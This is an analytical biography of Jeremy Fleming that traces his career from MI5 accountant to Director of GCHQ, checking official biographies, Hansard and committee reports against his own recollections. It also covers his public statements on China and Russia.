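# Jeremy Fleming: his career from MI5 officer to Director of GCHQ

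## From accountancy to deputy head of MI5, 1993 to 2017

Sir Jeremy Fleming trained as an accountant and joined MI5 in 1993. By 2013 he was its Deputy Director General, the second most senior post. He ran GCHQ from 2017 until May 2023 and has since advised companies on technology and security.

Britain has three main intelligence agencies. MI5, formally the Security Service, investigates and disrupts threats to national security inside the United Kingdom, often with the police. MI6, the Secret Intelligence Service, gathers intelligence mostly overseas and mostly from human sources. GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, gathers signals intelligence from communications and other electronic data, and also works on cyber security. Fleming described this division on the interview podcast "Leading", in an episode released on 9 February 2026 (The Rest Is Politics, 2026; transcribed by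 The Singju Post, 2026). He said that MI5 investigates while the other two largely collect intelligence, so when Islamist plots threatened British streets, MI6 and GCHQ had to aim their collection at whatever MI5 was investigating.

The agencies disclose little about the people who work for them. In July 1994 the Prime Minister, John Major, told the Commons that comment on agency matters could harm the agencies' effectiveness and the safety of their staff, according to the John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1994). The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023) sets out the committee's remit to oversee the agencies' policies, spending, administration and operations, but the committee does not document individual careers. The Record's *Britain’s cyber intel agency GCHQ to start search for new director* notes that the public does not generally know who even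 GCHQ's four directors general are. The main evidence for Fleming's years at MI5 is therefore a paragraph that the government released when he left, some later versions of it, and what he has chosen to recall in interviews.

### An accountant on secondment

Fleming grew up in Hampshire and went to state schools. He studied economic and social history at the University of Bristol, according to the GCHQ-era biography in Heroes of Adventure's *Sir Jeremy Fleming, Director GCHQ*. He joked on the podcast that he chose history mainly because it took up five hours a week. After some travelling, he went to work in the City of London and qualified as a chartered accountant.

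Fleming has told the story of how he joined MI5 at least three times, with small differences. In a Financial Times interview carried by the NZ Herald in 2021, his intelligence career began "almost by accident" when he applied for a job at the Ministry of Defence that turned out to be at MI5. Roula Khalaf, who interviewed him for the Financial Times in May 2023, wrote that he was working for the government practice of the accountancy firm Deloitte, which seconded him in 1993, and that the Ministry of Defence role was a pretext. On the podcast in 2026 he again called it a secondment, but he didn't mention Deloitte and attributed the move to serendipity.

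The versions agree on the main point, that he applied to one part of government and arrived in another. They are less clear about what he knew and when. In the transcript in The Singju Post, he said he found out "more or less" when he turned up, then corrected himself with "not quite", and a little later said he had "little idea" as he walked through the door. Someone could therefore have told him something beforehand. A pretext also implies that somebody arranged the disguise, which is slightly at odds with serendipity, though both can be true from his point of view.

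His dates on the podcast are imprecise too. He said that after a year the Director General, the head of MI5, asked him to stay and do "a proper job", a phrase that offended him. Asked who that was, he named Stephen Lander and, before him, Stella Rimington. Rimington led MI5 until 1996, so an invitation in 1994 would have come from her. He also said he was deputy head 25 years after he joined. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary appoints new GCHQ Director*, a press release of 20 March 2017 with a biography attached, gives 1993 as the year he entered government and April 2013 as the date he became deputy, a gap of twenty years. These discrepancies don't damage his story, but the official dates are the ones to use where the two conflict.

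### Bringing MI5's money into view

Khalaf reported that Fleming's first task was to open MI5's finances to parliamentary scrutiny. Fleming's own account is similar but gives him a slightly larger role. He said in 2026 that he "took over the finances" and found that all of the agencies' money was in the votes of the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, where the officials in charge had no idea what it was for. A vote is a sum that Parliament approves for a particular department and purpose. MPs who approved the defence budget in those years were therefore also approving intelligence spending, but could not see how much.

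Fleming's memory is right about most of the money, but "all" is too strong. Major gave the breakdown for 1993–94 in a written answer in Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 30 November 1993 vol 233 cc415-6W*, 1993). The Cabinet Office carried £197 million on an open vote titled "Secret Service". The Ministry of Defence carried roughly 80 per cent of the remainder and the Foreign Office 20 per cent, and together they paid the entire cost of GCHQ. The following spring, Major put the agencies' combined provision for 1994–95 at £881.486 million, around 8 per cent below the forecast for the previous year (*HC Deb 24 March 1994 vol 240 c344W*, 1994). That implies a total of about £960 million for 1993–94, of which the open vote covered only about a fifth.

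Ministers decided on the reform. Hansard's *HC Deb 24 November 1993 vol 233 c52W* (1993) records Major's announcement that spending by all three agencies would move to a single published vote from 1994–95. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public spending for Parliament, would have full access to it, with limited restrictions to protect some sources and particularly sensitive operations. The change accompanied the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which put MI6 and GCHQ on a statutory footing and created the Intelligence and Security Committee. According to Statewatch's *UK employs 10766 spies*, staff numbers were also published for the first time, with 2,235 people at MI5 and 6,228 at GCHQ.

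Fleming would have worked on MI5's side of this, getting the agency's accounts into a state that outsiders could inspect. Only the interviews connect him with it, and on the podcast he gave neither his title nor his grade. He treats the episode as formative. He argued in 2026 that the agencies should not take the trust of the public or Parliament for granted when they do such intrusive things, and have to earn their "licence to operate".

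### The argument for technology and data

The official record has no dates between the finance job and 2005. For this period, the UK government's biography lists international and Northern Ireland counter-terrorism, counter-espionage, cyber, and protective security as the fields he worked in. It does not state which came first, how long he spent in each or at what level he worked.

Fleming told the podcast that he had been "involved in the 9/11 Commission around data and intelligence", meaning the American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, but he did not explain what his involvement was. He said the work brought him into contact with large American technology companies in their early days. On his return, he and a number of other officers argued that MI5 needed to become "a technology and a data business". That was far from the MI5 he had joined in 1993, when he moved from open-plan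 City offices full of laptops to a building with yellowing bomb curtains and equipment that felt out of date.

The recollection fits the official chronology, since he joined MI5's board in 2005 with responsibility for technology. But it is his own account of his foresight, given more than twenty years later, and to his credit he shared it with unnamed colleagues.

By his account, the transformation began after the Commission, but the money and the national reorganisation came only after the London bombings of 7 July 2005, when four British terrorists killed 52 people on the transport system. Lord Evans, a former Director General, dates the expansion earlier. In the University of Bristol's *Lord Evans of Weardale, former Director General of MI5*, he recalled huge growth after September 2001, though he added that the Service was under-resourced at the time. The two accounts are compatible if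 the recruiting started after 2001 and the larger sums arrived after 2005.

According to the GCHQ-era biography on Heroes of Adventure, Fleming "helped shape" MI5's response to the bombings, but the 2017 version does not include this claim. Andrew Parker, who was Director for International Terrorism from 2005 to 2007 and later Director General, led the response, according to the UK government's *Andrew Parker*. Fleming probably contributed through technology, given his seat on the board, but neither biography specifies his contribution.

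### The Home Office and CONTEST

In 2007 Fleming went on secondment to the Home Office as Director of Strategy in a new unit, the Office for Security and Counter-Terrorism (OSCT). The UK government wrote in 2017 that in this role he "led on the revision" of CONTEST, the national counter-terrorism strategy. Ministers had adopted CONTEST in 2003 and first published details of it in 2006. The government published the revised strategy in March 2009 as *Pursue Prevent Protect Prepare*.

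The revision kept the existing framework, which is also its title. Pursue means stopping attacks, Prevent means stopping people from becoming terrorists or supporting violent extremism, Protect means strengthening defences, and Prepare means limiting the damage of an attack that cannot be stopped. Pursue and Prevent are meant to reduce the threat, and Protect and Prepare to reduce the country's vulnerability to it.

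The main change was how much the government was willing to explain. *Pursue Prevent Protect Prepare* includes a history of the international terrorist threat, an analysis of the forces sustaining it and assumptions about the next three years. These include that al-Qaeda would probably fragment and that smaller "self-starting" groups might become more common in Britain. *CONTEST (2009)*, an assessment published by the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid, describes the document as "a much expanded version" of the 2006 text. OSCT withheld the detailed delivery plans for security reasons.

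OSCT also put more weight on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and spread that work across all four strands. Counter-terrorism got its first Public Service Agreement, a formal set of government targets, with nine intended outcomes for measuring progress. The text also included the new Prevent strategy of October 2007, which had five main objectives and more than £140 million for its principal programmes in 2008–09. The government undertook to challenge not only violence but also lawful views that it judged to undermine shared values, though it promised not to outlaw them. 4NI's *Government unveils new anti terror strategy* highlighted a plan to train 60,000 workers, including store and shopping centre managers, to deal with terrorist threats.

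Parliament received the strategy well. In July 2009 the Commons Home Affairs Committee called the counter-terrorism apparatus "first-class" and praised OSCT, but warned that London's transport network remained extremely vulnerable (UK Parliament, *Report on Government’s counter-terrorism strategy*, 2009). In July 2023 the Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, told the Commons that the four-part framework had stood the test of time (Hansard, *Tuesday 18th July 2023*, 2023).

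It is hard to say how much of this was Fleming's work. The framework was older than his secondment. The 2009 text says OSCT led the update, with contributions from many departments and agencies, and OSCT's Director General chaired the board that oversaw delivery. The claim that Fleming led the revision comes from official biographies from 2017 onwards. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since a Director of Strategy would be the natural person for the job, but it doesn't show which ideas were his. The government did not give the date of his return to MI5, so it is unclear whether he was still at the Home Office when the text was published.

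### The Olympics and the deputy's post

Back at MI5, Fleming became director for intelligence collection and oversaw what the UK government called "a significant uplift in digital capabilities". He rose to Assistant Director General in 2011 and led MI5's preparations for the London 2012 Olympics.

Journalists have tended to overstate Fleming's role in the Olympics. The Global Government Forum's *New GCHQ chief arrives in wake of UK-US wiretap spat* (2017) describes him as leading counter-terrorism operations for the Games. The official claim is narrower. Fleming had the large job of preparing MI5, but according to the UK government's *Director General of the Security Service (MI5) Ken McCallum*, McCallum took charge of all counter-terrorism investigations and risk management in the run-up to the Games and during them. A directorate inside OSCT had been leading the security strategy across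 government since December 2008.

In April 2013 he became Deputy Director General, the post Parker had taken up in 2007. According to the government's 2017 summary, he was responsible for MI5's "core operational work"; according to the later GCHQ biography, he was responsible for all investigations and operations. McCallum, who became deputy in 2017, had the same remit, so the remit came with the post. The Director General, who ranks above the deputy, is accountable for MI5's operations as a whole.

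Such a wide remit puts Fleming in the chain of command for four years of MI5's work but reveals almost nothing about any one part of it. Neither official biography connects him with a named investigation in those years, or describes a decision that he took, refused or argued against. Such details are sometimes published. Parker's biography credits his teams with the lead role in disrupting the 2006 plot to bomb airliners, and McCallum's says he led MI5's strategic response to the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal in 2018. Fleming's biographies mention the Olympics and, in the later version, the 2005 bombings, but both came before he was deputy head. Crediting him with foiling a plot between 2013 and 2017, or blaming him for missing one, would be guesswork.

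### The texts with Andrew McCabe

On 30 July 2019 Stephanie Kirchgaessner and Nick Hopkins reported in the Guardian that Fleming had exchanged text messages in 2016 with Andrew McCabe, then deputy director of the FBI and so his nearest American counterpart. The Daily Beast's *Secret Texts Point to MI5 Role at Start of FBI Trump Investigation* summarised the story. The messages dated from the summer when the FBI opened its investigation into whether Donald Trump's campaign was colluding with Russia. They contained the phrase "our strange situation", which the Guardian took to refer to Russian interference. The two men had also shared their surprise at the result of that June's referendum on leaving the European Union.

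The texts are good evidence that the deputies were in direct and fairly informal contact at a sensitive moment, but weaker evidence for the rest. The phrase "our strange situation" has no stated subject, so its meaning depends on the reporters' reading. Raw Story's *Russian link between Trump and Brexit feared by FBI’s McCabe* (2019) went well beyond surprise at a result and described the pair as sharing concerns about a possible connection between the Brexit vote and Russian help for Trump. The reported messages do not establish what MI5 passed to the FBI, if anything, or whether Fleming was involved. When his podcast hosts pressed him in 2026 on whether anyone had looked for Russian interference in the referendum, Fleming replied that the agencies "certainly were not blind to that sort of threat" and did not mention McCabe.

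Many people had expected Fleming to become the next head of MI5, according to the interview in the NZ Herald. But the top job at GCHQ became vacant first, and the Foreign Secretary, Boris Johnson, appointed him to it in March 2017.

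## Director of GCHQ, 2017 to 2023: official records and outside scrutiny

The Director of GCHQ is a permanent secretary, the top grade of the civil service. The Foreign Secretary appoints the Director and has day-to-day responsibility for the agency, while the Prime Minister has overall responsibility for intelligence and security. According to the UK Government's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2021-22*, the head of each agency must report every year to the Prime Minister and the relevant Secretary of State, and may report to either at any time. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 makes the Director responsible for GCHQ's efficiency and for ensuring that it collects only what its functions require and stays out of party politics. The Director must also supply information to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose *Annual Report 2019–2021* (2021) explains that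 only a Secretary of State can withhold it.

### The appointment

Robert Hannigan, Director since 2014, announced in January 2017 that he would step down once the government had found a successor. Sir Mark Lyall Grant, the National Security Adviser, chaired the recruitment process and said that Fleming had emerged from "a strong and competitive field". The Prime Minister, Theresa May, agreed to Johnson's choice. The government did not name the other candidates. The Record reported in 2023 that the listing for the Director's job circulates only among a restricted group that includes senior intelligence officials and police chiefs.

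The announcement on 20 March came a few days into a row with Washington. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, had repeated a claim by the Fox News commentator Andrew Napolitano that Barack Obama had used GCHQ to spy on Donald Trump. GCHQ rarely comments on such allegations, but it called this one "utterly ridiculous" (Miller, *Donald Trump's Wiretapping Claim Refuted by GCHQ*, 2017). The Prime Minister's spokesman said the White House had promised not to repeat the claim (MPR News, *White House promises not to repeat claim that UK spied on Trump*, 2017).

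Accounts differ on whether anyone apologised. A Western diplomat said Spicer was very apologetic when the British ambassador confronted him at a dinner, while Fortune (2017) cited other accounts in which there was no formal apology. The row did not concern Fleming, who was still at MI5, and the search for a new Director had begun weeks earlier. He took office on 10 April.

### Staff and money

The Intelligence and Security Committee publishes GCHQ's staff numbers but redacts its budget, because budget figures would help adversaries work out the scale and focus of GCHQ's activities. The table gives full-time equivalent staff and recruitment from the committee's annual reports.

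| Year to 31 March | Staff at year end | Recruits | Recruitment target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,988 | 568 | 550 |
| 2018 | 6,348 | 686 | 612 |
| 2019 | 6,791 | 798 | 792 |
| 2020 | 7,107 | 531 | 527 |
| 2021 | 7,181 | 377 | 859 |
| 2022 | 7,082 | 386 | 588 |
| 2023 | 7,162 | 586 | 820, later cut to 601 |

The starting staff figure, from the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2017–2018*, dates from ten days before Fleming arrived. Staff numbers rose by about a fifth over six years, but nearly all of the increase came in the first three. Recruitment fell far short of its target in 2020–21 and remained below target afterwards. In the year to March 2022, the headcount fell for the first time in five years of published figures. The Record attributed the recruitment difficulty to slow hiring, the gap between public and private pay for cyber specialists, and the pandemic.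 The 2023 target was lowered during the year because GCHQ could not recruit and vet people quickly enough.

GCHQ credited him on his official page with leading "a significant period of growth". That is fair, but all the agencies were growing. The Intelligence and Security Committee later restated GCHQ's 2017 staff total as 5,922, which means its staff grew by 21 per cent by 2023. MI5 grew by 28 per cent over the same period, using the 2017 figure from the Intelligence and Security Committee (2021). Spending from the Single Intelligence Account, which funds all three agencies, rose from £2.88 billion in 2016–17 to £4.36 billion in 2022–23, not adjusted for inflation, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). Ministers had chosen to spend more on intelligence generally, and Fleming decided how GCHQ used its share.

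One of GCHQ's largest projects was a shift towards computer network exploitation, which means getting into computer networks to collect intelligence. GCHQ wanted to become "a more active organisation", running operations on the internet. The programme was already on its list of major projects for 2016–17, so Fleming inherited it. He took it through a second stage and then an expansion. In 2021–22 GCHQ reached one of the expansion's three delivery milestones and deferred the other two. The following year it reached four of five milestones and cancelled the other.

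The war in Ukraine strained the workforce in a different way. GCHQ moved staff into work on Russia and Ukraine and cut back elsewhere, though the published reports redact most of what it cut. It told the committee that its intelligence had been fundamental to the British assessment of the risk of conflict.

Fleming gave diversity more personal attention than most subjects, and in 2019–20 he became GCHQ's first Inclusion Champion. The agency set up a network for ethnic minority staff, put members of it on interview panels, and aimed for women to make up half of its recruits in 2021–22. The Record reported that critics, including government ministers, dismissed these efforts as "woke", while the agencies regarded a mixed workforce as an advantage over their adversaries. The mean gender pay gap fell from 12.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.7 per cent in 2021, but the median gap rose from 10.9 to 12.6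 per cent between 2021–22 and 2022–23. The median ethnicity pay gap also widened, from 9.2 to 11.5 per cent. Hiring more women and ethnic minority staff at junior grades can widen pay gaps for a time, so these figures are weak evidence that the policy failed, though they offer little sign that it succeeded.

### Who founded the National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the public-facing part of GCHQ that advises on and responds to cyber attacks. Several companies that Fleming has joined since 2023 have linked him with its creation. The quantum computing company OQC (2025) credited him with "establishing" it. *Former Director of UK's Intelligence and Cybersecurity Agency Joins Oxford Quantum Circuits* (2025), a summary of OQC's announcement on the trade site The Quantum Insider, uses "founding" instead. SandboxAQ (2024) wrote that he "oversaw the establishment"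 of the centre.

The National Cyber Security Centre was set up before Fleming joined GCHQ. The Chancellor, George Osborne, announced the plan in November 2015 and the centre opened in October 2016, according to the BBC's *GCHQ put 'image before cost' with new building*. Fleming was deputy head of MI5 throughout that period and moved to GCHQ six months after the opening. In the March 2017 press release, Lyall Grant thanked Hannigan for his important role in setting up the centre, and Fleming praised Hannigan for expanding GCHQ's cyber mission through it.

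GALLOS Technologies' *Sir Jeremy Fleming joins GALLOS as Chair of the Strategic Advisory Board* (2023) says he "led the development" of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). That wording is easier to defend, since the centre was very new when he arrived. But according to the account GCHQ and the Cabinet Office gave for the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Aboca Advice* (2024), the NCSC's chief executive ran it day to day. Fleming was responsible for it as part of GCHQ but was "not involved in detailed cyber security issues".

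A company announcing a new adviser benefits from making his past role sound large. The Advisory Committee was judging whether Fleming's inside knowledge would give a cyber security firm an unfair advantage, and a Director who had stayed out of the detail posed less of a risk. A reasonable reading is that Fleming oversaw and represented a centre that others had founded, and that its chief executives, first Ciaran Martin and then Lindy Cameron, ran it.

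In May 2017, a month after Fleming took office, the WannaCry ransomware attack forced the NHS to cancel 19,000 appointments. That December the government blamed North Korean actors. During the pandemic the NCSC turned to protecting hospitals, vaccine research and supermarket logistics, and reported a threefold increase in ransomware incidents. The committee redacts the share of GCHQ's effort that goes to cyber security, so its reports don't show how much the NCSC grew.

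In November 2020 the Intelligence and Security Committee called the 2016 process for selecting the centre's London headquarters "unacceptable". Osborne had overruled the National Security Adviser's strong advice to reject Nova South, an office building near Westminster, and the resulting shortfall took almost £3 million a year out of GCHQ's budget. Fleming had no part in choosing the building, but he had to run the agency with the reduced budget. The UK Government's *Intelligence and Security Committee Report ‘GCHQ Accommodation Procurement’ Government Response* (2021) thanked the committee and argued that the country had needed a "coherent lead authority" on cyber security.

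### Manchester and the centenary

GCHQ announced a new site in Manchester on 12 April 2018, hours before Fleming spoke at the NCSC's annual conference in the city, as Tech Monitor (2018) reported. It was his first public speech as Director. He paid tribute to those who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, and said that GCHQ staff had worked long hours on it with the police and MI5, according to GCHQ's *Speech at CyberUK18* (2018).

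Fleming opened GCHQ's Manchester base, in Heron House in the city centre, but the plan to expand in the region predated his appointment. The site was part of an accommodation strategy dating from 2016, which aimed to build up a large presence in the north-west over five to ten years.

Fleming was more clearly responsible for GCHQ's centenary in 2019. The agency marked it with events including an exhibition at the Science Museum in London, and the Prince of Wales visited its Cheltenham headquarters. GCHQ's authorised history, *Behind the Enigma* by the historian John Ferris, came out in October 2020. For the 75th anniversary of VE Day, GCHQ released the last message it had intercepted from a German military network in the Second World War.

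### Attacking Islamic State, and the National Cyber Force

In the Manchester speech, Fleming disclosed that GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence had carried out a "major offensive cyber-campaign" against Islamic State, as quoted in the BBC's *UK launched 'major' cyber-attack on Islamic State*. An offensive cyber operation disrupts an adversary's systems, whereas ordinary signals intelligence only collects from them. He said Britain had never before attacked an enemy's online activity so persistently and methodically in support of military operations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Launches Offensive Cyber-Weapons Against Islamic State*, he said the operations had helped to suppress the group's propaganda, made it harder to coordinate attacks, and protected coalition forces on the battlefield.

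The committee's report for 2017–18 lists operations against the group's "media machine" among GCHQ's main achievements, which supports the claim that the campaign took place. But that list also came from GCHQ, and neither account gives figures that an outsider could check. Fleming's own contribution was deciding to talk about the campaign, or at least being the person who did so.

Two years later the government set up a permanent organisation for this work, the National Cyber Force. It brings together people from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, MI6 and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory under one command to carry out offensive operations against hostile states, terrorists and criminals. It replaced the National Offensive Cyber Programme, which GCHQ formally closed. Defence officials dated the force's launch to the start of the 2020–21 financial year, and the government announced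 it in November 2020. In 2021 the force developed cyber options to help protect British forces during the evacuation from Afghanistan, one of the few specific tasks that have been made public.

OQC credited Fleming with "co-founding" the force, and this claim is better supported. He led one of the two main partners when it began, and its first commander, James Babbage, had been a GCHQ officer for nearly thirty years. *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026) reports that the force published its first doctrine paper in 2023, calling its operations "accountable", "precise" and "calibrated", but gave little detail on how it applies ethical standards in practice. The force's third commander took over in September 2026.

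### Huawei and the 5G networks

The most public technical question of Fleming's years was whether British operators could use equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in their 5G mobile networks. The NCSC's early advice was cautious but did not recommend banning Huawei. In April 2018 it told operators to avoid ZTE, a smaller Chinese supplier, because it saw no way to mitigate the risk. It treated Huawei differently, partly because engineers at a centre in Banbury had been examining the company's products since 2010. In July 2018 the board overseeing that centre said it could offer only limited assurance about the risks. Ciaran Martin still argued in February 2019 that Britain could manage them, provided operators kept suppliers like Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the network and did not depend on any one company.

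In a speech in Singapore a few days later, on 25 February, Fleming said that China's place in the technology was a much bigger question than Huawei, and that countries had to understand the opportunities and threats, wherever the supplier was from. He did not call for a ban and left the decision to ministers, who were still reviewing the telecoms supply chain.

In January 2020 ministers largely followed the NCSC's approach. They barred Huawei from the core of the 5G network and limited it to 35 per cent of the outer part, which connects to people's phones. They reversed the decision on 14 July. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

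Ministers attributed the reversal to a change in American sanctions that May, which cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that the company would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and was no longer confident of managing the security risk. The American government and a group of Conservative MPs had been pressing for a ban for months, so the sanctions may not fully explain the decision. But because ministers cited a new development, the reversal was not an admission that the earlier advice had been wrong on the facts at the time. Fleming's private advice to ministers is not public.

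### The court and the committee

On 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a challenge to bulk interception. In bulk interception, an agency collects large volumes of communications and then searches them using "selectors" such as email addresses. Campaign groups and journalists brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, disclosed in 2013 how much internet traffic GCHQ and its American partner were collecting.

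The court accepted that a state may use bulk interception, but found that the British rules violated the right to privacy. It identified three faults:

- A minister authorised the warrants, with no approval from anyone independent of the government.
- Applications for warrants did not have to state the categories of selector that analysts would use.
- Analysts did not need prior internal authorisation to use selectors linked to an identifiable person.

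It also found that the rules violated the right to free expression by giving too little protection to journalists' confidential material. It found no violation in how Britain received intelligence from foreign agencies.

The government replied that the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had already replaced much of the law in question. Under that Act a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's warrant, which deals with the first fault. The rules the court examined came from an Act of 2000, and the applicants had lodged their complaints before Fleming joined GCHQ. But the old rules were still in force when he arrived, so he ran the agency under them for a time. GCHQ had already begun a programme to comply with the new Act, and Lyall Grant credited Hannigan with much of the preparation. The judgment was against the United Kingdom and made no finding about any Director.

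The Intelligence and Security Committee published its report on Russia on 21 July 2020. It found that the government had not sought evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and asked for a retrospective assessment. It also found that no organisation had wanted to take the lead in protecting democratic processes from such interference, an issue it called a "hot potato". The committee said that the Official Secrets Acts were out of date.

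The government published its reply the same day, according to Parallel Parliament (2021). The government said it had seen no evidence of successful interference and a retrospective assessment was unnecessary. This did not really answer the committee's complaint that nobody had looked properly. Ministers did eventually act on the law, and in its 2022–23 report the Intelligence and Security Committee welcomed a National Security Bill with new offences of sabotage and foreign interference.

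Fleming is on the committee's list of witnesses for 2018–19, when it was working on Russia, so he probably gave evidence to that inquiry. The committee criticised the government and the agencies together. If any of the criticism applies to him, it applies more to his work as deputy head of MI5 at the time of the referendum than to his work at GCHQ.

Two security incidents at the end of Fleming's term concerned GCHQ itself. In late 2022 GCHQ told the committee about an internal investigation, and the committee said the case raised concerns about recruitment and vetting. Redactions hide almost everything else about it. In March 2023 a former GCHQ employee, who had left the previous November, attacked and seriously injured an American intelligence officer on secondment to the agency in Cheltenham. The attacker later pleaded guilty to attempted murder. The committee said the two incidents raised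 questions about GCHQ's "security culture and systems". Fleming was accountable for both as head of the agency, but the committee did not attribute either to a decision he had made.

The committee also asked him about the "revolving door" after Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, resigned to join Amazon. Fleming said that such moves helped GCHQ refresh its skills, attract talent and build relationships with companies, and that it had policies to manage the risks. The committee still wanted more scrutiny of former senior staff. Within a year, Fleming was applying for permission to take private-sector jobs.

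### Departure and honours

GCHQ announced in January 2023 that Fleming would leave, and that it would choose his successor through an internal civil service competition. In April the government named Anne Keast-Butler, who in May became the first woman to hold the post. Like Fleming, she was deputy head of MI5 when she was appointed.

He became a Companion of the Order of the Bath (CB) in the 2017 New Year Honours, before his appointment to GCHQ, so that award must reflect his work at MI5. He became a Knight Commander of the Order of St Michael and St George (KCMG) in the Birthday Honours of June 2021, four years after becoming Director. *Sir Jeremy Fleming*, a profile by the speaker agency Cyber Security Speakers, attributes both honours to services to national security.

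He was also honorary colonel, a ceremonial role, of a reserve unit in the Royal Corps of Signals until August 2023. GCHQ's profile also lists him as a fellow of two professional bodies, the Institute of Chartered Accountants and the Institute of Engineering and Technology.

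## What he has said in public on Russia, China, disinformation and AI

As Director, Fleming gave lectures, wrote for magazines and edited a BBC news programme for one morning in December 2022. These statements show what he thought and what GCHQ was willing to let him say. They are weaker evidence that his claims about Moscow or Beijing were true, because the intelligence behind them stayed secret. He could be imprecise even about his own agency. In April 2021 he told an Imperial College London audience that over the past four years "we've established" the NCSC, which already existed when he became Director.

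### China and the "moment of reckoning"

That lecture, the *Director’s 2021 Vincent Briscoe Lecture* (2021), was about who would control the technologies that Britain depends on. Fleming argued that the West had driven most technological development, and that shared values among the countries involved had made industry standards global, but that leadership was now moving east. He warned that illiberal governments could build their values into standards and equipment, and that countries that bought the equipment would import those values. Without action, he said, the West would no longer shape the key technologies, so it faced "a moment of reckoning". Imperial's own report of the event, Brogan's *GCHQ Director*, used the phrase in its headline.

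Fleming compared Russia's activity to a flaw in one phone app, which could be serious, but the owner could probably use another app. He said China had the potential to control the global operating system. He warned that a badly designed smart city could track its residents, and that a digital currency could let a government look closely into people's lives. He attributed other weaknesses to the internet's designers, who had put access ahead of security, and to companies, which had naturally shaped standards to suit their commercial interests.

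Fleming proposed sorting technologies into a pyramid. He said Britain should keep a very small number at the top under its own control, including parts of the cryptography that protects its most sensitive information. Below those, it should encourage a range of suppliers, mostly from countries that share its values. For everything else, it should use its buying power to get consumers a good deal and safe products. Deciding where a technology belongs is the hard part, as ministers had found with Huawei, and he gave only loose tests for doing so.

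Fleming's argument had become more pointed by October 2022, when he gave the annual security lecture, *If China is the Question, What is the Answer?*, at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He called China's rise the national security issue "that will define our future". He said the Chinese Communist Party used technology to control its markets, its citizens and the countries within its influence. He found it paradoxical that the Party was strong but also afraid of free speech, open standards and its own people.

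He gave several examples:

- New IP was a proposal to redesign some of the internet's basic rules, which Chinese companies put to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. Fleming said it would fragment the internet and give governments more control. It had not taken root there.
- China's central digital currency would let the state monitor users, and might one day help it evade some sanctions.
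- BeiDou, China's rival to the GPS satellite network, was going into exports to more than 120 countries.

Anyone can check most of these facts, but whether they show a threat is disputed. Fleming conceded that BeiDou on its own might look like "sharp-elbowed competition", but said it was part of a strategy when considered alongside the Party's motives. His listeners had to take his reading of those motives largely on trust. He inferred the state's role in New IP from the fact that big Chinese technology companies rarely act on standards without the Party's direction. That inference is reasonable, but an outsider could have made it without secret intelligence.

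He also contrasted Chinese surveillance with the British debate over bulk data, which he said GCHQ had welcomed. Two months later, he told the BBC that Edward Snowden's disclosures, which had done much to start that debate, had cost Britain and others "a lot of blood and money and wasted effort". The two statements are compatible, since the second criticised the leak and not the debate. The previous year's European Court judgment against Britain's older interception rules slightly weakens his contrast, though the court's ability to rule against the government is part of the difference he was describing.

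Fleming wanted more investment in quantum computing, better protection for research, and affordable alternatives for countries tempted by cheap Chinese systems. He did not want to exclude China. A week later, RUSI's *The UK and the Chinese Technological Challenge* asked whether Britain had the capacity to respond. Fleming had partly answered this by saying that Britain could not recreate Taiwan's semiconductor industry.

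Since leaving office he has sounded more relaxed about particular cases. In the February 2026 podcast interview, he said Britain had been "shy" about calling China a threat, but he didn't assume that Chinese technology was always dangerous. He would first ask how much a sector mattered to the country, then what weaknesses a foreign supplier would introduce. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he dismissed fears that China would tap a cable near its planned London embassy, saying Britain knew where its cables were and might notice if China used a tunnelling machine. He rejected any comparison of America and China as threats, but worried that politics was driving the turnover of American intelligence chiefs.

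### Putin's misjudgements

Fleming spoke at the Australian National University in Canberra on 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. In *Director GCHQ's speech on global security amid war in Ukraine* (2022), he said that Vladimir Putin had misjudged Ukrainian resistance, the coalition that would form against him, the effect of sanctions and the ability of his own army. He said Russian soldiers had refused orders, sabotaged their equipment and accidentally shot down one of their own aircraft. He added that Putin's advisers were afraid to tell him the truth, but that the scale of the failure must still be clear to the regime. The Spectator published text from the speech under Fleming's name, with the title *Inside the Kremlin's great lie machine*.

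He thought China's president, Xi Jinping, was calculating more carefully. Xi had not condemned the invasion, presumably because it helped him oppose the United States, and he wanted to keep his options open on Taiwan. But Fleming thought a close alliance with a government that ignored the world's rules did not serve China well, because China hoped to write those rules.

Fleming's judgement that Putin had miscalculated has held up well, but his later remarks about Russia's remaining strength have not. In the RUSI lecture he said that Russian forces were exhausted, their munitions were running out and Ukraine was turning the tide. According to the BBC's *Chinese technology poses major risk*, he added that there were no signs yet of nuclear weapons use. More than four years later Russia was still attacking. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli put Russian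 casualties at over 1.6 million and said that more attrition was most likely. As head of MI6 she also had access to secret intelligence, and like Fleming she was speaking for a government that supports Ukraine.

His account of the cyber war also shifted. In Canberra he said that people surprised by the lack of a catastrophic cyber attack had missed the point, because GCHQ had never thought such an attack was central to Russian doctrine. In August he wrote in The Economist that Russia's combined use of cyber and conventional force had achieved less than "we (and they) expected". The two statements are compatible, but in the later one he admitted some surprise. In that article, *The head of GCHQ says Vladimir Putin is losing the information war*, he gave much of the credit to Ukraine, which had been building its defences since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russian strikes had also destroyed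 some of the networks that Russian hackers were trying to infect.

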